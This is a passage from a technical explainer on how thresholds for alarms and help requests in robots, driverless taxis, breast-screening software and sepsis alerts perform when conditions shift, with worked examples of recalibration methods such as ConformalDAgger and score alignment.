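Xu and colleagues tested whether alarm limits set using ordinary runs still worked in new conditions. In simulation, they moved a camera up by 10 centimetres partway through each run. This lowered the robot's success rate, from 77% to 53% on the hardest assembly task, but the old limits still worked well. They also tested real robots. For a folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. For a cleaning task, they gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With most of the scores they tried, the old limits flagged too many runs. In some tests, close to 100% of successful runs set off false alarms, instead of 5%.

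Small samples can't explain a change of that size. One of the cleaning robots had only 12 successful runs for setting the width of the band, too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, but the method could still guarantee 1/13, or 7.7%. A more likely cause is that the score measures unfamiliarity, and every run with a green towel is somewhat unfamiliar. This kind of alarm can go off all the time after a shift, whereas overconfident classifiers ask for help too rarely. With one type of controller, the cleaning robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs with the green towel, so an alarm that went off every time would interrupt 38 successful runs to catch 12 failures.

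Xu and colleagues note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and could count as failures. The alarms generally did better with limits based on successful runs in the new conditions, but setting those limits requires someone to watch the robot there and record which runs succeed.

### Adjusting the threshold once the expert answers

As soon as an expert answers a request in the target environment, the agent has feedback and can use it. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, propose ConformalDAgger, in which a robot learns from a person who sometimes takes over. The robot places an interval around each action it plans and asks for help if the interval is wider than a fixed limit. Whenever the person acts, the robot checks whether that action lies inside the interval and changes the width by

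(γ/p) · (e − α).

Here e is 1 if the person's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, α is the acceptable share of actions outside, γ sets the size of the adjustments, and p is the probability that the robot would get an answer at that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, an action outside the interval widens it by 0.045 and an action inside narrows it by 0.005. These adjustments cancel out when one action in ten is outside.

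Dividing by p corrects a bias in the answers. Suppose the robot doubts 20% of its steps and always asks about them, and the person's action is outside the interval in 30% of these cases. The robot is confident on the other 80% of steps, where it gets an answer at one step in five and the person's action is outside the interval 5% of the time. The true share outside is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 10%. Among the steps with answers, the share is 19%, because more than half of those steps are doubtful ones. Counting each answer from a confident step five times brings the estimate back to 10%, as importance weights would.

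The correction fails if the robot gets answers only when it asks. In that case, p is zero on steps where the robot is confident, and the share outside could rise from 5% to 50% on those steps without affecting the data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by having the person step in at a random 20% of steps, whether or not the robot had asked.

The share of actions outside the interval provably approaches α in the long run, but the guarantee is loose for short episodes. With 100 steps, answers at a fifth of them, and γ equal to 5% of the largest possible error, the bound guarantees only that the share is within 25 percentage points of the 10% target.

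In a simulated task, the robot carried a cup to the place a person preferred, and the person then changed their mind. The share of steps on which the person acted immediately rose from about 20% to 60%. It rose only to about 30% with an older method, which asks for help when several copies of the robot's controller disagree and a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ greatly from the person's. The right action had changed while the scene looked the same (a concept shift), and the random checks could reveal this even where the robot was confident. A real robot wiping a whiteboard also asked for help more often after its teacher switched from straight strokes to a zigzag.

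When the environment changed instead, with the robot starting from a new position, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the older methods. The new position changed the robot's observations but not the person's goal, so the older methods' warning signs could still work.

Random checks are also hard to get outside an experiment. People usually step in when they see a robot going wrong, so the chance of an answer, p, is unknown and depends on the errors the robot is trying to estimate. To keep p known, a developer has to schedule the checks. At the rate Zhao and colleagues used, a 100-step episode would need about 20.

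## What happened when deployed systems met new conditions

A few operators and hospitals have published what happened when they applied a fixed rule for calling on people to conditions it was not designed for. These cases involve driverless taxis, breast screening and hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company added this check as a precaution during early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests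 came in faster than the staff could answer them.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals failed as early as noon but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. But the city's head of emergency management told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet.

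A fairly small rise in demand can overwhelm a help desk. Suppose 20 assistants need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, waits are short. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits seven and a half minutes.

The cost rule from the first section treats the cost of asking, c, as fixed, but in a backlog c rises with every request. If a long wait raises c tenfold, a car should ask only where help reduces its chance of error by ten times as much as before. A rule applied to each car separately also leaves out the delay that one request causes for the others. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the stranded taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

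Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. It says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars, since only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any point that afternoon and evening. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that taxis blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

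Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often. Neither change needs labels. But whether the cars can safely ask less depends on how often they would be wrong at dark signals without help. Nobody can calculate that from the 7,000 crossings, because Waymo doesn't separate the crossings a car made alone from those an assistant confirmed. A threshold that made cars ask less often would have shortened the queue that evening, but it might also have caused some dangerous crossings, and the published figures are too coarse to tell.

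The outage also doesn't show how often such failures happen. A failure on this scale leads to hearings and filings, so it is much better documented than an outage that the cars handle well. Waymo mentions smaller outages in which the rule worked but doesn't say how many there were.

### Breast screening with newer scanners

In British breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms, and a panel settles disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google program that could replace the second reader. The program gives each case a cancer score and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score is above a threshold. Unlike a confidence threshold, this one brings in people when the score is high. If it is set too low, the panel gets too many cases.

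Kelly and colleagues first ran the program on the records of 115,973 women, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. It recommended recall for 6.5% of them. The rate was 6.3% among women scanned with an older Hologic machine and 10.9% among those scanned with a newer Hologic model. These were different women, so the scanner may not explain the whole difference.

In late 2023 and early 2024, the program scored 9,266 cases at two screening services without affecting anyone's care. Its thresholds came from the older data. In the first weeks it recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

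More cancer can't explain recall rates this high. Screening found cancer in only 0.8% of the women, so even a doubling would have added less than one percentage point. The program also still ranked cases as well as before. In both the old and the new data, the probability that a breast with cancer scored higher than one without was 0.98, so the problem was where the cut-off was set.

The full outcomes weren't known yet, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate to reset the thresholds, aiming for a rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. Afterwards the human rate was 4.7% at both services. The program recalled 6.7% of women at the first service, which met the target, and 10.0% at the second, which missed it by more than three points. The human rate had also changed since the first weeks, rising at one service and falling at the other.

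Researchers can learn more about other thresholds from a silent trial than from an incident. The program scored every case and people read every case, so Kelly and colleagues could work out what the original thresholds would have done in the later weeks. But when only the program suspected a cancer, they couldn't tell whether it was right, because nobody called the woman back to check and the trial was too short for a cancer to come to light in another way.

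### Sepsis alerts in 28 hospitals and hospital groups

Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted how many alerts the first version would produce at a fixed threshold of 6 as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first cases to 21% three weeks after. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many alerts, and the university paused them between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

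Some of this rise came from a drop in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen to 14% with no new alerts. But alerts also rose from 953 a day to 1,363, so staff had more alerts to handle as well as sicker patients. The study didn't measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. It gives a better idea of how widespread the problem was than a single incident would, although all 24 hospitals were going through the same pandemic and the smaller ones varied a lot.

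The second version of the model lets each hospital retrain it on local records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had retrained it this way. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Other visits that also trigger an alert | Alerts that are right |
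|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Retraining may have caused part of the difference, because it gave each health system a slightly different model with its own scale of scores.

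But a new threshold can't remove the whole difference. At the same 60%, Michigan's false alarm rate was over four times MetroHealth's, because the model ranked patients less well there. The probability that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without was 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in the complex patients of large referral hospitals, especially when it begins during the stay. The first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

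### Realigning the scores after a scanner change

If the ranking survives a change of equipment, as it did in the British screening trial, an operator may be able to repair the threshold without labels. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a method called unsupervised prediction alignment. It leaves the threshold alone and converts the new scanner's scores to the old scanner's scale:

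1. Collect the program's scores for a reference set of patients from the old scanner and for a set of recent patients from the new one. For each set, work out what share of patients falls below each score.
2. Match each score from the new scanner with the old score that has the same share of patients below it, and join the matched points with straight lines.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in this way, then apply the old threshold.

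If F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of patients below score s, the converted score is

T(s) = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s)).

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.60, and 20% of patients on the old scanner score above it. On the new scanner, 20% score above 0.75, so the conversion maps 0.75 to 0.60. A patient who scores 0.70 on the new scanner is above the threshold before the conversion but below it after.

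The method works perfectly if the new scanner only stretches or shifts the scores and the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose every patient who would have scored s on the old scanner scores g(s) on the new one, where g(s) always rises with s. The share of patients below g(s) on the new scanner then equals the share below s on the old one, so the conversion turns g(s) back into s.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a breast cancer classifier and set its threshold on images from a Hologic scanner, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cancers the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it doesn't flag. They then applied the classifier to images from three other makes of scanner, using 1,000 unlabelled cases from each for the alignment and 2,500 others for the test. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus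 specificity minus 1.

| New scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index rose greatly on the Giotto scanner, to 0.651. Sensitivity and specificity were about equal again, so both were about 83%. The index hardly changed on the other two scanners, but alignment largely restored the balance between missed cancers and false alarms, which the old threshold had upset there too. The Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from Britain, so the scanner may not have been the only difference.

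Alignment needed only about 250 new cases to restore the balance, and many screening sites see 500 within days. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update that suddenly made the images sharper, and refitted the alignment every week on the previous two weeks of cases. The classifier soon recovered. On this schedule, the correction is complete only from the third week after an update. The classifier still uses the old conversion in the first week, and in the second week it uses one fitted to cases from both before and after the update.

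At a single threshold, the method is equivalent to matching a budget for calls, as ReDAct does for language models, because it fixes the share of cases that the program flags. But it also converts the whole scale of scores. On the Giotto scanner, the average gap between the scores and the true cancer rates fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner. An operator can therefore keep using several thresholds or reading the score as a level of risk.

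The conversion keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't correct a ranking that the new scanner has made worse. Roschewitz and colleagues chose tasks in which the ranking stayed fairly accurate. At a site like Michigan in the sepsis study, alignment would not remove the extra false alarms or missed cases.

### When disease really is more common

Alignment also assumes that disease is about as common at the new site as at the old one. Suppose both sites have the same scanner and 1,000 patients each, but 10% of patients are sick at the old site and 30% at the new one. This difference is a label shift. The program flags everyone in the high and middle bands for a doctor to see.

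| Score band | Old site: sick | Old site: healthy | New site: sick | New site: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 18 | 150 | 14 |
| Middle | 33 | 63 | 99 | 49 |
| Low | 17 | 819 | 51 | 637 |

The program flags 164 patients at the old site. With the same threshold, it flags 312 at the new site and misses 51 sick patients. Alignment treats the additional high scores as an effect of the equipment and brings the number of flagged patients back down to 164. The program then flags only the high band, so it misses 150 sick patients, half of the total. It no longer sends patients in the middle band to a doctor, although their chance of being sick has risen from 34% to 67%.

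Suppose instead that the new site has the same share of sick patients, 10%, but a different scanner, which raises the scores just enough to put 164 patients in the high band and 148 in the middle one. The operator sees the same scores as before, but this time alignment is the right response. The next table compares the mean loss per patient, counting 1 for each missed case and 0.11 for each patient sent to a doctor. It assumes that the patients whom the new scanner lifts above the threshold are typical of the old low band.

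| Why the scores rose | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner, same patients | 0.048 | 0.035 |
| Same scanner, more disease | 0.085 | 0.168 |

In this example, aligning when disease has become more common does about six times as much harm as failing to align after a scanner change.

Roschewitz and colleagues warn against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days before each correction so that a person can check whether the patients have changed too. If the operator knows how common the disease is at the new site, they can reweight the reference set to match. In the example, giving each sick reference patient a weight of 3 and each healthy one a weight of 7/9 raises the flagged share of the reference set to 31.2%. This matches the share at the new site, so alignment leaves the threshold unchanged. But the operator needs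 diagnoses or a good outside estimate to know how common the disease is.

The disease can also look different at the new site, for example because patients come in at a later stage. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this manifestation shift and warns that nobody can correct it without strong assumptions about how the appearance has changed.

Breast screening suits alignment fairly well because cancer is rare and about equally common in similar populations. In the tests above, 2.5% of the reference images showed cancer, compared with 1.8% or 1.9% of the images from the new scanners. That difference is too small to move the threshold much.

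The assumption would be dangerous for sepsis. Catching 60% of cases with the second version takes alerts on about 5% of visits at MetroHealth and 19% at Michigan, based on the rates that Wong and colleagues report. If Michigan had aligned its scores to MetroHealth's, it would have issued alerts on only 5% of visits and caught far fewer cases. In the first weeks of the pandemic, aligning scores to the earlier ones would have kept alerts at 9% of patients. Because fewer people were in hospital, daily alerts would have fallen from 953 to about 620, while the remaining patients were much sicker on average.
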